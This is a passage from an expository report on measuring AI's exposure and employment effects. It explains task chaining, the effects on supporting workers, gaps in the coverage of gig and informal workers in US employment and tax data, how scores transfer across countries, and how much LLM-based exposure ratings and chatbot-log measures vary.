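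The driver loses work because generated video removes the need to take the crew to a location. Chaining doesn't fully explain this loss. Demirer and colleagues assume that the steps stay the same, in which case driving would interrupt a chain because AI can't do it. A physical step may therefore protect the work around it only until someone finds a way to make the product without that step.

### How firms regroup the remaining work

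Over a longer period, firms can also change which steps belong to which job. In the model, a worker's wage rises with the total skill the job requires, and the firm pays that wage even for hours spent on simple tasks. Splitting a job lowers the skill and wage each new job requires, but workers then spend time handing work to one another. A professor wipes the board, for example, because finding a lower-paid worker to do it in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

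For each job, the wage bill is:

wage bill = total skill × (working time + time spent handing work over)

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three tasks:

| Task | Skill | Working time | Time to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Three separate jobs cost 18.5 in total. Combining A and B brings the total to 18 because it avoids the long handover after A, so the firm employs two people. If AI reduces the skill needed for A from 3 to 1 and nothing else changes, three separate jobs cost 10.5 and combining A and B costs 11, so the firm would split the work among three people.

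AI can also make jobs broader, because a firm wastes less money by giving one skilled person several tasks if AI shortens them. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. Either outcome could affect supporting workers. A coordinator who mainly passes work between specialists might lose that role if the specialists' jobs merge. If jobs split instead, checking AI output could become a separate job.

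### What the O*NET tests found

Demirer and colleagues tested the short-term part of their model, in which job boundaries stay fixed. They used the human exposure labels from 2023 and Anthropic's data on which O*NET tasks people bring to its chatbot, Claude. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to arrange each occupation's tasks in a plausible sequence.

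Tasks done with AI tended to appear next to each other. Runs of consecutive AI tasks had an average length of 1.45, which is short but longer than in 1,000 random reorderings. The researchers then compared similar tasks in different occupations, controlling for the type of occupation or activity. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did. Tasks two places away made no clear difference.

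The O*NET data did not clearly support a third prediction, that occupations use less AI when their exposed tasks are scattered. The estimates were small and not statistically significant. The pattern did appear in a separate set of 525 business processes for which practitioners had documented the order of the steps. Demirer and colleagues think the recorded order made the effect easier to detect. That is plausible, but they had to label those steps by matching them to similar O*NET tasks, and only 12% were labeled exposed.

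All of these results are associations. Neighbouring tasks may both involve AI because they resemble each other in ways the controls miss. Gaps in O*NET's task lists could also make two tasks look adjacent when workers do something else in between. The O*NET tests make comparisons only within occupations, so they can't show whether AI use in an advertising agency affects a driver.

### When cheaper production creates more work

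Lower prices can increase sales, which may also help supporting workers. Suppose AI makes editing faster, the price of filmed advertisements falls, and clients order 20% more of them. Each advertisement still needs a shoot, so the driver's total hours rise by 0.30 × 20%, or 6%.

Generated video is different because some of the extra advertisements won't need a driver. If total output grows by r and generated video takes a share a of it, then:

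number of shoots compared with before = (1 + r) × (1 − a)

With generated video at 40% of output, the driver's hours change as follows:

| Growth in total advertisements | Change in shoots | Change in driver's total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −40% | −12% |
| 25% | −25% | −7.5% |
| 67% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | +20% | +6% |

Output has to grow by two-thirds to keep the driver's hours steady. If generated video took 80% of the market, output would have to grow fivefold. More production can offset the driver's lost hours only if enough of it still happens on location.

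Economists have long made a similar argument about the whole economy, criticising the "lump of labour" theory that there is a fixed amount of work to do. When workers become more productive, people can afford to buy more, which creates demand for labour elsewhere. Autor and colleagues agree that the amount of work isn't fixed, but note that labour demand keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of income stays constant. In the United States, that share has fallen by about 10% since the early 2000s.

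Growth elsewhere may not help the person who loses work either. When American cities adopted mechanical telephone switching between 1920 and 1940, local employment of telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% within a decade. New kinds of work can make up for lost jobs in total employment, but Autor and colleagues find that younger and more educated people disproportionately do that work, so a driver with fewer shoots may have little chance of getting it.

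Employers' reports can also overlook supporting roles. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Palagashvili reports that firms describing AI's effect on tasks use it far more often to assist workers than to replace their tasks. An advertising agency could truthfully say that AI assists its workers even after cancelling half its shoots, because the drivers and caterers who lose work are employed by other companies.

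### Measured effects on suppliers

An industry can depend on many jobs outside it, as semiconductors show. Brookings counted US semiconductor job postings from 2023 onwards and found nearly three times as many when it included suppliers. It also cites research by Bilge Erten, Joseph Stiglitz and Eric Verhoogen on the CHIPS Act, which subsidises US chip production. Their estimate of the law's effect on jobs roughly doubled when they included suppliers and construction.

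These figures measure growth, and a decline might not follow the same pattern. Builders do much of their work before a chip factory opens, so a later fall in chip production would affect them less than the factory's operators. Job postings also show hiring plans, not hours worked. Brookings adds that some suppliers serve several industries, which makes it hard to tell how many of their jobs depend on any one industry.

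Employers asked why jobs were lost may not know the underlying cause. Legis1 reports that in the early 2000s, employers making mass layoffs attributed about 11,000 lost jobs a year to offshoring. Later research linked Chinese imports to about 76,000 lost manufacturing jobs a year in the same period. The figures measure different things, since a factory can lose customers to imports without moving work abroad. Similarly, a transport company that loses bookings to AI-generated video could report weak demand without knowing the reason.

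The semiconductor figures and the chaining tests don't measure what happens to supporting workers in film, advertising, publishing or translation. To test the driver example, researchers would need to count shoots before and after advertisers adopted generated video, and link those counts to the hours that drivers, caterers and other suppliers worked. They would also need the total number of advertisements, to separate the effect of generated video from a general change in demand. Production unions may hold some of the hours data, but only for crew members whose contracts require employers to report hours.

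## Which gig and informal workers do the figures leave out?

A driver or set builder who works on film shoots may well be self-employed. Whether an exposure estimate includes that person then depends on which employment figures the researchers used. The United States has four main sources, and they count different people over different periods:

| Source | Who supplies the data | What it counts | Period |
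|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | Employers | Employees' jobs, by detailed occupation | Survey rounds over three years |
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Households | People, by main job | One week each month |
| Contingent Worker Supplement | CPS households | Contractors, on-call workers and agency workers | One week, in occasional years |
| Tax forms | Firms, platforms and taxpayers | People with payments or earnings to report | One year |

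### What the employer survey omits

The OEWS is the most detailed source on occupations. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the May 2025 estimates cover about 830 occupations and come from a sample of about 1.1 million workplaces. The estimates leave out most of agriculture, the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, unpaid family workers, and household workers, such as a nanny hired directly by a family.

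The Bureau draws its OEWS sample of workplaces from state unemployment insurance files, where a freelancer with no staff normally has no entry. Officers and staff of incorporated firms count as employees, so a graphic designer who draws a salary from her own incorporated company can appear in the OEWS, while a designer with the same clients and no company cannot.

The appendix to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, a study of how workers move between occupations, argues that managers probably classify their employees' jobs more accurately than the employees do, which is an advantage of asking employers.

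Some official figures include the self-employed. For its ten-year employment projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics builds a table of about 800 occupations that combines the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey with other surveys. The Bureau's *Employment Projections Data Overview* explains that the data on self-employed workers come from the Current Population Survey, and that a crosswalk distributes these workers among the occupations. Researchers who weight exposure scores with this table therefore include many freelancers whom they would miss by using the OEWS alone.

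The crosswalk can still assign people to the wrong detailed occupations, even when the total number of workers is right. Suppose one CPS category contains 10,000 self-employed people and corresponds to two detailed occupations, with exposure scores of 0.80 and 0.20. If the crosswalk assigns 80% of them to the first occupation and 20% to the second, their average score is 0.68. If the real split is 30% and 70%, the average should be 0.38.

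### How the household survey treats second jobs

The CPS covers far more kinds of work. It samples about 60,000 households a month. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, people count as employed if they did at least one hour of work for pay or profit in the survey week. That includes freelancers, nannies, farm workers and undocumented immigrants, although the survey does not identify which respondents are undocumented.

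The main weakness of the Current Population Survey (CPS) for measuring exposure is its treatment of second jobs. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics comparison of its household and payroll surveys, the CPS, which is the household survey, counts a person with two payroll jobs once, while the payroll survey counts that person twice. The CPS takes the person's occupation from the main job, the one with the most hours.

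The CPS would classify someone who delivers food for 25 hours a week and translates documents for 15 as a delivery worker. If delivery has an exposure score of 0 and translation a score of 0.80, the person's exposure weighted by hours is 15 × 0.80 ÷ 40, or 0.30, but the recorded occupation gives 0. If AI then takes over all the translation, the survey would still count the person as an employed delivery worker. It would record a fall in total hours, but not that the lost hours were in translation.

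The recorded occupation can also overstate exposure. A bookkeeper with a score of 0.70 who works 30 hours and delivers food for another 10 has an hours-weighted score of 0.53.

If the delivery worker is self-employed in both lines of work, the CPS does not record a second job, because its definition of a multiple jobholder requires at least one job as an employee. This may be common. *The Changing Nature of Work*, a 2026 volume of research on employment arrangements, describes new Census Bureau data that link self-employed people to businesses without employees. In these data, a third of the self-employed hold several self-employed jobs at once.

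Even when the CPS records a second job, it collects few details. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1997) reported that interviewers asked about the occupation of a second job in only a quarter of the sample. If that is still the practice, and the sample contains 70,000 employed people of whom 5% have two jobs, a month of interviews yields the occupations of fewer than 900 second jobs, an average of one or two for each of several hundred occupations.

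The Bureau's CPS earnings figures exclude all self-employed people, incorporated or not, so a study that weights exposure by these earnings leaves out freelancers even if its worker count includes them.

### What the Contingent Worker Supplement adds

The Bureau of Labor Statistics occasionally adds questions about temporary jobs and alternative work arrangements to the Current Population Survey (CPS). Its *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024) gives the results for July 2023. About 11.9 million people, or 7.4% of workers, were independent contractors in their main job, up from 6.9% in 2017. Contract work was a second job for 1.9 million people, some of whom may also have been contractors in their main job.

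Contractors are much more common in some fields than in others:

| Occupational group | Independent contractors, July 2023 |
|---|---|
| All workers | 7.4% |
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 13.2% |
| Construction and extraction | 15.1% |
| Personal care and service | 19.7% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 28.1% |

The last group includes designers and writers, whose work a chatbot or image generator can do in part. Cleaning and construction work is mostly physical, so an employer survey that misses contractors leaves out people at both ends of the exposure scale. It still includes some contractors, because about 15% of them were not self-employed, and those with their own corporations may count as employees.

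The supplement provides less information about platform work. In the 2023 questionnaire, the Bureau asked about jobs found through an app or website, but it left the answers out of its main release. These questions are hard to write. *The Changing Nature of Work* notes that respondents misunderstood an earlier set, and that a different survey reduced the problem by asking for the platform's name.

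Surveys that ask about a single week also miss some app workers, because many people do app work only occasionally. *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes how the Bureau tested its questions on 472 members of a paid online panel before revising them. Of the 247 who had done app work in the past four weeks, 34 had done none in the past week, so a one-week question would have missed about one in seven of them.

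That proportion does not apply to the whole country because the researchers deliberately recruited gig workers. People who take paid surveys may also have unusual working patterns. The question's wording was also a problem, since several participants said in interviews that they took its five examples, which included food delivery and tutoring, as the complete list. Some people in the online test reported training AI, so a well-designed question could help find some of the annotators who have no occupation code.

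The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026) sets out a new version of the survey for July 2026. It would cover the previous four weeks, include people who were not employed in the survey week, and ask respondents what kind of work they did and for how many hours. Those last questions matter most for measuring AI exposure, because "platform worker" describes how someone finds work and could mean a courier or a programmer.

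Even surveys that reach platform workers may record them under a broader job title that leaves out the digital part of their work, according to *Counting the Hustle* (2023), a Census Bureau working paper.

### How many people do platform work?

Tax records cover a whole year, so they include people who work for only a few weeks. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the 1099, a form on which a business reports payments to contractors and other non-employees. The researchers identified more than 90 labour platforms and counted the people who received a 1099 from at least one of them. They excluded platforms for selling goods or renting out property.

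About 5.6 million people received such a form for 2023, three times as many as in 2019. (The paper's main text gives 5.8 million, up from 1.9 million.) Most of the growth came in 2020 and 2021, when food and grocery delivery expanded. The number did not fall when the economy recovered.

The number of people reporting other contract work on business tax returns fell 11.5% from 2018 to 2023. Nearly all of the decline had happened by 2020, before the release of ChatGPT, so it is not evidence that AI was replacing freelancers.

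The two trends nearly cancel out in the total. Contract work of all kinds involved 11.2% of the workforce in 2018, after a correction for missing forms, and 11.3% in 2023, although the work had shifted towards driving and delivery. Suppose platform workers have an average exposure score of 0.10 and other contractors 0.50. If the platform share of contractors rises from 10% to 30%, the average for all contractors falls from 0.46 to 0.38, even if no one's job changes.

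Measured over a full year, platform work is usually a sideline. Garin and colleagues found that before the pandemic, about 85% of platform workers used it to supplement wages from an ordinary job. Most of the recent growth in platform work has been among people who took in less than $20,000 before expenses.

Surveys that ask about shorter periods count fewer platform workers. Atkins, Brummet and Johnson (2026), in *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, estimate that 1.6% of adults had platform work as their primary job in the past week, and that 4.4% did some in the past six months. *The Changing Nature of Work*, drawing on the same research, reports that platform work was the main source of earnings for 64% of those doing it in a given week. Together, these figures imply that about 2.5% of adults did some platform work in a week, a little over half the six-month figure.

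The yearly and weekly results can both be right. Suppose someone loses an office job in March, delivers food for six weeks and then returns to office work. The delivery work is a sideline in the annual data but a main job in the weekly data for those six weeks. Garin and colleagues did find that people from industries with more unemployment claims in 2020 were more likely to start platform work. The definitions also differ because Atkins and colleagues include people who sell goods or rent out property through platforms.

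### How reporting incentives distort tax data

The count of 5.6 million depends on rules about who must send a form. A platform that pays workers directly has to report payments of $600 or more. But ride-hailing companies generally describe themselves as intermediaries and use a different form. For most of the period, federal law required that form only if a driver took in more than $20,000 from more than 200 transactions. A courier who earned $1,000 could therefore appear in the data while a driver who took in $15,000 in fares did not.

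Before 2017, most large platforms sent tax forms to all their drivers, even when they weren't required to. Some then stopped reporting smaller amounts, and nearly a million workers a year disappeared from the federal data. Garin and colleagues could see this because Massachusetts and Vermont required state forms for amounts of $600 or more. Platform work kept growing in those states' records while the national series flattened.

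This makes the threefold increase after 2019 less certain. A driver who switched to delivery during the pandemic might have had no form in 2019 and one in 2021, and so would look like a new platform worker. If, for example, one million drivers were missing in 2019 and none in 2023, the number would have risen from 2.9 million to 5.6 million, slightly less than double. But some drivers were probably missing in 2023 as well. In Chicago, which publishes its own data, the number of ride-hailing drivers fell by about 60% in 2020 and was still about 20% below its 2019 level in 2024, so some drivers may have left platform work altogether.

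Workers' own tax returns also miss many platform workers. About 70% of people with a tax form from a platform filed a self-employment return in 2018, but only 55% did in 2023. At the 2023 rate, the returns would show about 3.1 million out of 5.6 million people. Some of the others may have had little profit left after expenses, and some may not have known they had to file. Garin and colleagues also see a growing problem with tax compliance.

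Tax credits can instead encourage people to report more income. The Earned Income Tax Credit supplements low earnings, and over part of its range, the payment grows as reported income rises. Some people therefore have a reason to declare cash income they might otherwise leave out, or to exaggerate it. The number of people who reported self-employment without a matching 1099 rose over the period. Garin and colleagues suggest that a temporary expansion of tax credits in 2021 may be one reason, but they can't rule out a real increase in work done directly for consumers.

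The raw data also show a sudden fall in contractors in 2019 because the tax authority never fully processed that year's paper forms. Garin and colleagues estimate that the true number was about 1.3 times the recorded one. Platforms file electronically, so the unprocessed forms did not affect the count of platform workers.

Garin and colleagues still consider the 1099 the best source on gig work over time, because it does not depend on how workers understand a survey question or whether they pay their taxes. But the tax data classify self-employed people by self-reported industry rather than occupation, and a freelance accountant and a freelance photographer in the same industry need different exposure scores. Work for cash between private individuals usually produces no form.

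### How large is the coverage error?

Missing workers distort an average in the same way as missing tasks. If u is the share of workers who are missing from the data, then:

true exposure = (1 − u) × covered exposure + u × missed exposure

Subtracting the covered exposure from both sides gives the size of the correction:

true exposure − covered exposure = u × (missed exposure − covered exposure)

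The table applies the formula to covered workers with an average score of 0.40, first with missed workers who are more exposed and then with missed workers who are less exposed:

| Share of workers missed | True exposure if missed workers score 0.60 | True exposure if missed workers score 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 28% | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The 7% row roughly matches the share of contractors among all workers, and the 28% row roughly matches their share in the arts and media group. An estimate for the whole economy might therefore be off by only a point or two, while an estimate for an occupation where half the workers are freelance could be off by ten points.

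Errors from missing different groups can also cancel out in the national average. Suppose the workers a data source covers have an average exposure score of 0.40, and it misses two groups, each 5% of all workers, with scores of 0.70 and 0.10. The missed workers also average 0.40, so the national average is still correct.

The headcount for an occupation can be too low even when its average exposure score is correct. If the data include 100,000 employees in an occupation but omit 28% of its workers, the true total is 100,000 ÷ 0.72, or about 139,000. A retraining plan based on those data would leave out about 39,000 people, whatever their exposure.

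Headcounts can exaggerate the effect of leaving workers out when those workers are part-time. Suppose a source misses 10% of workers, who each work a quarter of the hours others do. They account for 0.10 × 0.25 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25) of all hours, or 2.7%. If the counted workers have an exposure score of 0.40 and the missed workers 0.60, including the missed workers raises average exposure per hour from 0.40 to only 0.405. Hours are the better measure for estimating how much work AI could affect, and headcounts are better for estimating how many people might need help.

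The AI exposure of the workers left out is the hardest number to find, because freelancers may do a different mix of tasks from employees. A freelance designer may spend a day a week looking for clients and sending invoices, which an employed designer's task list would not show. A better survey can reduce the share of workers missed, but measuring freelancers' exposure requires a separate study of their tasks.

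*The Changing Nature of Work* describes research by Abramowitz and Joung, who used a language model to read job descriptions from two long-running American household surveys and sort self-employed people into types. Informal self-employed work was associated with more manual skills and fewer abstract ones, and Black and Hispanic workers were overrepresented in it. Since language-model exposure is generally higher in abstract work, leaving out informal workers probably makes average exposure look too high, although leaving out freelance writers would have the opposite effect.

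### Using American scores where informal work is common

In the United States, the figures may miss a few percent of workers across the whole economy. In many poorer countries, most work is informal. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has in recent years put informal work at a little under 60% of employment worldwide. If a country's figures covered only formal jobs and missed 60% of workers, and the average exposure score was 0.40 for covered workers and 0.20 for missed workers, true exposure would be 0.28 rather than 0.40.

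Household surveys can count many of these workers, but researchers still have to assign them exposure scores, and most scores come from American task lists. According to the ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), only a few countries, including the United States, Italy and Germany, have extensive and regularly updated information on the tasks in different jobs.

The simplest way to carry over the scores is by crosswalk:

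1. Calculate a score for each American occupation from its O*NET tasks.
2. Match the occupation to a category in the International Standard Classification of Occupations, and average the scores if several American occupations fall into one category.
3. Multiply each category's score by the number of people who work in it in the other country, then divide the sum by total employment.

Step 2 has the same weighting problem as averaging O*NET's specialties. The larger assumption is that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. The ILO warns that tasks under one title can vary widely between countries, partly because countries differ in education and in how much of their economy is formal.

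An American exposure score could be too high or too low for someone whose work is less specialised. Suppose American bookkeepers have a score of 0.70. A person who keeps the books in a small informal shop might spend half the day serving customers and moving stock, tasks with no exposure to AI, so the correct score would be 0.35. Now suppose American nurses have a score of 0.30 because other staff handle most of the billing and records. A nurse in a small clinic might do that paperwork too. If it takes a fifth of the nurse's time and has a score of 0.90, the correct score is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 0.42.

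### Adjusting for local tasks and internet access

Some researchers replace part of the American data with local information. One approach the ILO describes matches O*NET descriptions by meaning to questions in the World Bank's STEP survey, which asks workers in some developing countries about their skills. Another estimates how exposure varies with a country's characteristics and extends the pattern to places without task data. Carbonero and colleagues (2023) applied a method of this kind to Laos and urban Vietnam. Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) used the OECD's adult skills survey to estimate exposure in many countries.

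Gmyrek and colleagues at the ILO avoided a crosswalk from American occupations by asking a language model to judge tasks listed under the international classification. They later combined its answers with a survey of workers and a review by experts. This approach does not by itself show whether a clerk in one country does the same tasks as a clerk in another.

These methods extend the scores to more countries, but the ILO says they add uncertainty because some surveys are old and countries differ in ways the models may not capture.

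The occupational mix can make a large difference to measured AI exposure, even before any adjustment for tasks. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries have high AI exposure, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. In high-income countries, the share is 8.5% for women and 3.9% for men.

The figure for low-income countries is more sensitive to mistakes than the figure for high-income countries. If researchers wrongly placed an occupation with 0.4% of all jobs below the threshold for high exposure, correcting the error would double the low-income figure from 0.4% to 0.8%. The same correction would raise the high-income figure from 5.5% to 5.9%.

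Many workers also lack the equipment or internet connection to use AI. The ILO lists infrastructure among the factors that affect adoption. Where wages are low, an employer may have little reason to pay for software to do a worker's task.

A simple adjustment multiplies an occupation's exposure score by the share of its workers who have internet access. If the score is 0.40 and half the workers have access, the adjustment puts usable exposure at 0.20. But workers with access probably do more computer work than those without. If the two groups score 0.60 and 0.20, the average is still 0.40, but usable exposure is 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.30, so the simple adjustment would understate it by a third.

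This calculation measures whether workers can use AI themselves, which is a poor guide to whether they can lose work to it. Someone who writes letters and fills in forms for neighbours may have no internet connection, but customers with smartphones can ask a chatbot to write the same letter. For people who work online for clients abroad, such as freelancers in Bangladesh, the clients' access to AI may matter more than conditions in the workers' own country. Multiplying these workers' exposure by the national rate of internet access would make them look safer than they are.

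## Do new ratings, chatbot logs or worker surveys fix the scores?

Researchers have tried to repair exposure scores in three ways: having newer AI models rate the tasks again, counting what people ask chatbots to do, and surveying workers about their use of AI. Better ratings can reduce rating error, but they can't add a missing task or worker. Chatbot logs and surveys measure where people actually use AI at work. They could also reduce coverage error if they included people and activities that official data miss, but most of these measures use O*NET's existing tasks as their categories.

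### Newer models, same instructions

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, applied the 2023 rating instructions to O*NET tasks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure was 0.14 with one model and 0.51 with another, a 3.6-fold difference. The models agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026). If every task has one correct label, at least one model is wrong each time two disagree, so when two models disagree on 43% of tasks, at least one of them must mislabel more than a fifth of all tasks.

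The disagreement is even larger for the most exposed occupations. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that one model put 3% of occupations in the high-exposure group and another put 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The models' rankings barely correlated, so rescaling the scores to a common average wouldn't make them agree.

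Lund and colleagues note that the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work, and gave more stable results for purely physical or purely linguistic work. One plausible reason is that tasks in mixed jobs often have a part a chatbot can do and a part it can't. If a site supervisor inspects scaffolding and writes up the defects, the rater has to guess which part takes longer.

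These differences affect the results of employment research. When Yin and colleagues ran the same regression with each model's scores, the estimated effect on individual workers varied 2.4-fold. At county level, one model's scores gave a statistically significant negative effect, and another's gave a positive effect that was not significant. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin recommends publishing the range of plausible estimates instead of a single number.

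AI raters don't always disagree this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* had three newer models rate whether AI could learn a job through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and their occupation scores had correlations of about 0.97. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) had fourteen models rate Chinese job adverts and found a reliability of 0.81 for AI exposure, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both studies changed the models as well as the instructions, so it is unclear what made the ratings more consistent. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't show that they are right.

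### Ratings based on evidence

A model that rates a bare task statement can rely only on its training. To give the model more information, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, collected about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts and used software to pick out the passages most relevant to each O*NET task. They gave the model these passages along with survey data on the occupation's working conditions, such as how much face-to-face contact it involves.

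The evidence made the ratings more stable. Without it, changing only the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, changed the label for more than 20% of tasks, compared with under 1.6% when the evidence was included. When the two methods gave different labels, AI judges and human annotators preferred the evidence-based one in over 72% of cases.

Neither result shows that the labels are correct. A model that reads the same passages each time will tend to repeat itself, even if the passages are misleading. In a later paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues did not rely on preference tests of this kind because the tests had used selected sets of tasks.

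The later paper presents an index that researchers can update. Seven models with publicly available weights rate every occupation-task pair in O*NET, and they rate a pair again when the most relevant evidence changes. These updates address a major weakness of the 2023 scores, which describe the AI of that time.

The new ratings also seem to rank tasks better. Among the tasks that the 2023 scores treat as exposed, some have recorded use of Claude and others don't. The 2023 scores rank a task with recorded use above one without about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. The new ratings do so 64% to 67% of the time.

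This improvement comes from using several models, since adding evidence mainly lowered the scores and did not improve the ranking of tasks. With all seven models weighted equally, the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69.0 million to 39.0 million when evidence was added. But the version without evidence also left out the working-conditions data and an instruction to split each task into parts, so the test can't show which of these changes lowered the scores.

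Mouchel and colleagues also produced a calibrated version, which weights the models so that their scores better match recorded Claude use. In that version, paralegals rise from 0.53 in the 2023 scores to 0.86, and court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21. Because most tasks have no recorded use, the calibration gives about half the weight to the model with the lowest average score.

Neither version settles how much credit to give tasks that need extra software. This table shows how many million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5:

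| Credit for tasks that need extra software or image handling | 2023 GPT-4 labels | New ratings, equal weights | New ratings, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions count more exposed workers than the 2023 labels do when tasks that need additional software get no credit, but far fewer when those tasks get full credit. The newer models more often rate a chatbot alone as enough, but their ratings less often rely on someone building additional software.

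### Combining several scores

Researchers can also combine existing scores instead of replacing them. Lund and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Frank and colleagues found that exposure scores were only weakly correlated and sometimes pointed in opposite directions. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five scores explained 29.8% of the variation in risk between occupations. Adding this combination to education, skills and region raised the share of variation explained by 18 percentage points, to 75.5%.

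Combining scores can reduce rating error when the scores are wrong in different directions. It can't correct mistakes they share, and the frameworks that Lund and colleagues list as inputs all use O*NET to describe occupations. Unemployment has many causes besides AI, so a score can predict unemployment better without being a more accurate measure of what AI can do.

### How chatbot logs become scores

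AI companies have published data on the tasks people bring to their chatbots. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, describe how Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to occupations:

1. Software converts the text of each conversation, and each O*NET task statement, into a set of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It assigns the conversation to the task whose numbers are closest.
3. It adds up the conversations assigned to each occupation's tasks to get the occupation's share of the total.

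*Working with AI* (2025) matches work activities to 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. It also estimates how well the chatbot did, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and an automated check of whether it completed the task.

Some usage measures still depend on the 2023 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues describe a measure by Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic that gives a task a positive score only if it has at least 100 recorded uses and a 2023 score of 0.5 or more. If GPT-4 wrongly labelled a task E0 in 2023, the task's usage score is zero however often people use Claude for it. A task can also score zero because people use another company's chatbot for it. Only 7.6% of the matched tasks have a positive score.

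### What happens when only the logs change

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of logs affects estimates of AI's effect on employment. They repeated the same regression, changing only the exposure measure. The regression compares employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after the end of 2022, using 13.1 million observations from US census survey data for 2015 to 2024.

Among the measures that don't correct for who uses the platform, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points. The smallest estimate uses conversations on Claude's consumer version from December 2024, and the largest uses conversations on the same version from February 2026. A researcher who chose the later release over the earlier one would therefore get an estimate 1.9 times as large.

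Yin and Ogut also compared the consumer version of Claude with Anthropic's enterprise channel, which companies use to connect their own software to it. They combined each channel's conversations with the 2023 ratings. In all three releases they compared, the consumer scores were associated with lower employment and the enterprise scores with higher employment.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of the enterprise estimates was statistically significant and only one of the three consumer estimates was significant at the 5% level. When Yin and Ogut used conversation shares without the 2023 ratings, both channels were associated with lower employment.

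None of these figures is a reliable estimate of what AI did to jobs. For six of the ten measures, employment trends in the more and less exposed occupations already differed before 2022.

### Separating who uses a chatbot from what they use it for

Yin and Ogut divide the error in log-based scores into parts:

platform score = R × true exposure + task-selection error + random error

Here R shows how well the platform represents an occupation:

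R = occupation's share of conversations ÷ occupation's share of employment

Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32.3% of consumer Claude conversations but 3.4% of employment, so R, the first share divided by the second, is 9.5. For food preparation and serving occupations, the shares are 0.7% and 8.8%, so R is 0.08.

The second part, task-selection error, arises because people may use a chatbot for an unrepresentative mix of their tasks. Yin and Ogut can calculate R and divide by it, but they lack the data to remove task-selection error.

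For example, two occupations might both have a true exposure of 0.40. If R is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their platform scores are 0.80 and 0.20, and dividing by R brings both back to 0.40. But if task selection adds 0.10 to the first score, the corrected result is 0.90 ÷ 2, or 0.45.

For the measure that combines Claude conversations with the 2023 ratings, the correction shrank the estimated fall in employment by 93%, from 0.139 to 0.010 percentage points, and the estimate was no longer statistically significant. For Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole, the estimate shrank by 42%, from 0.191 to 0.110 points. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers also replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the occupation ranking.

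Yin and Ogut treat the original and corrected estimates as the ends of a plausible range. The range holds only if task selection distorts the scores in the same direction as the mix of occupations, which they assume. Across five releases of Claude data, the correction removed about half of the variation in the estimated employment effect. The other half may come from changes in the tasks people bring to Claude or from mistakes in matching conversations to tasks.

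Even perfectly corrected chatbot logs would not show who had lost work. A translator who loses every client to AI stops asking a chatbot for help with translations. The logs would record less AI use in translation because AI had replaced more of the work.

### Asking workers directly

Surveys can include people who don't use AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026. The respondents come from a commercial online panel and receive a small payment. The researchers weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey (CPS) on demographics, employment and occupation.

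Each worker enters a main occupation and picks the closest match from a list. The survey then shows the ten O*NET work activities that rank as most important for that occupation. The worker selects the ones that are part of the job, then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. This gives an adoption rate for each activity:

adoption rate = workers who use AI for the activity ÷ workers who do the activity

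The share of workers using generative AI for their jobs has risen from 33% to 45%, according to an Equitable Growth summary also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. Bick and colleagues describe this use as widespread but shallow. Four in five detailed occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six has a rate above 70%, and no single activity has a rate that high. People who do very similar work therefore often differ in whether they use AI, which a single score for their occupation can't show.

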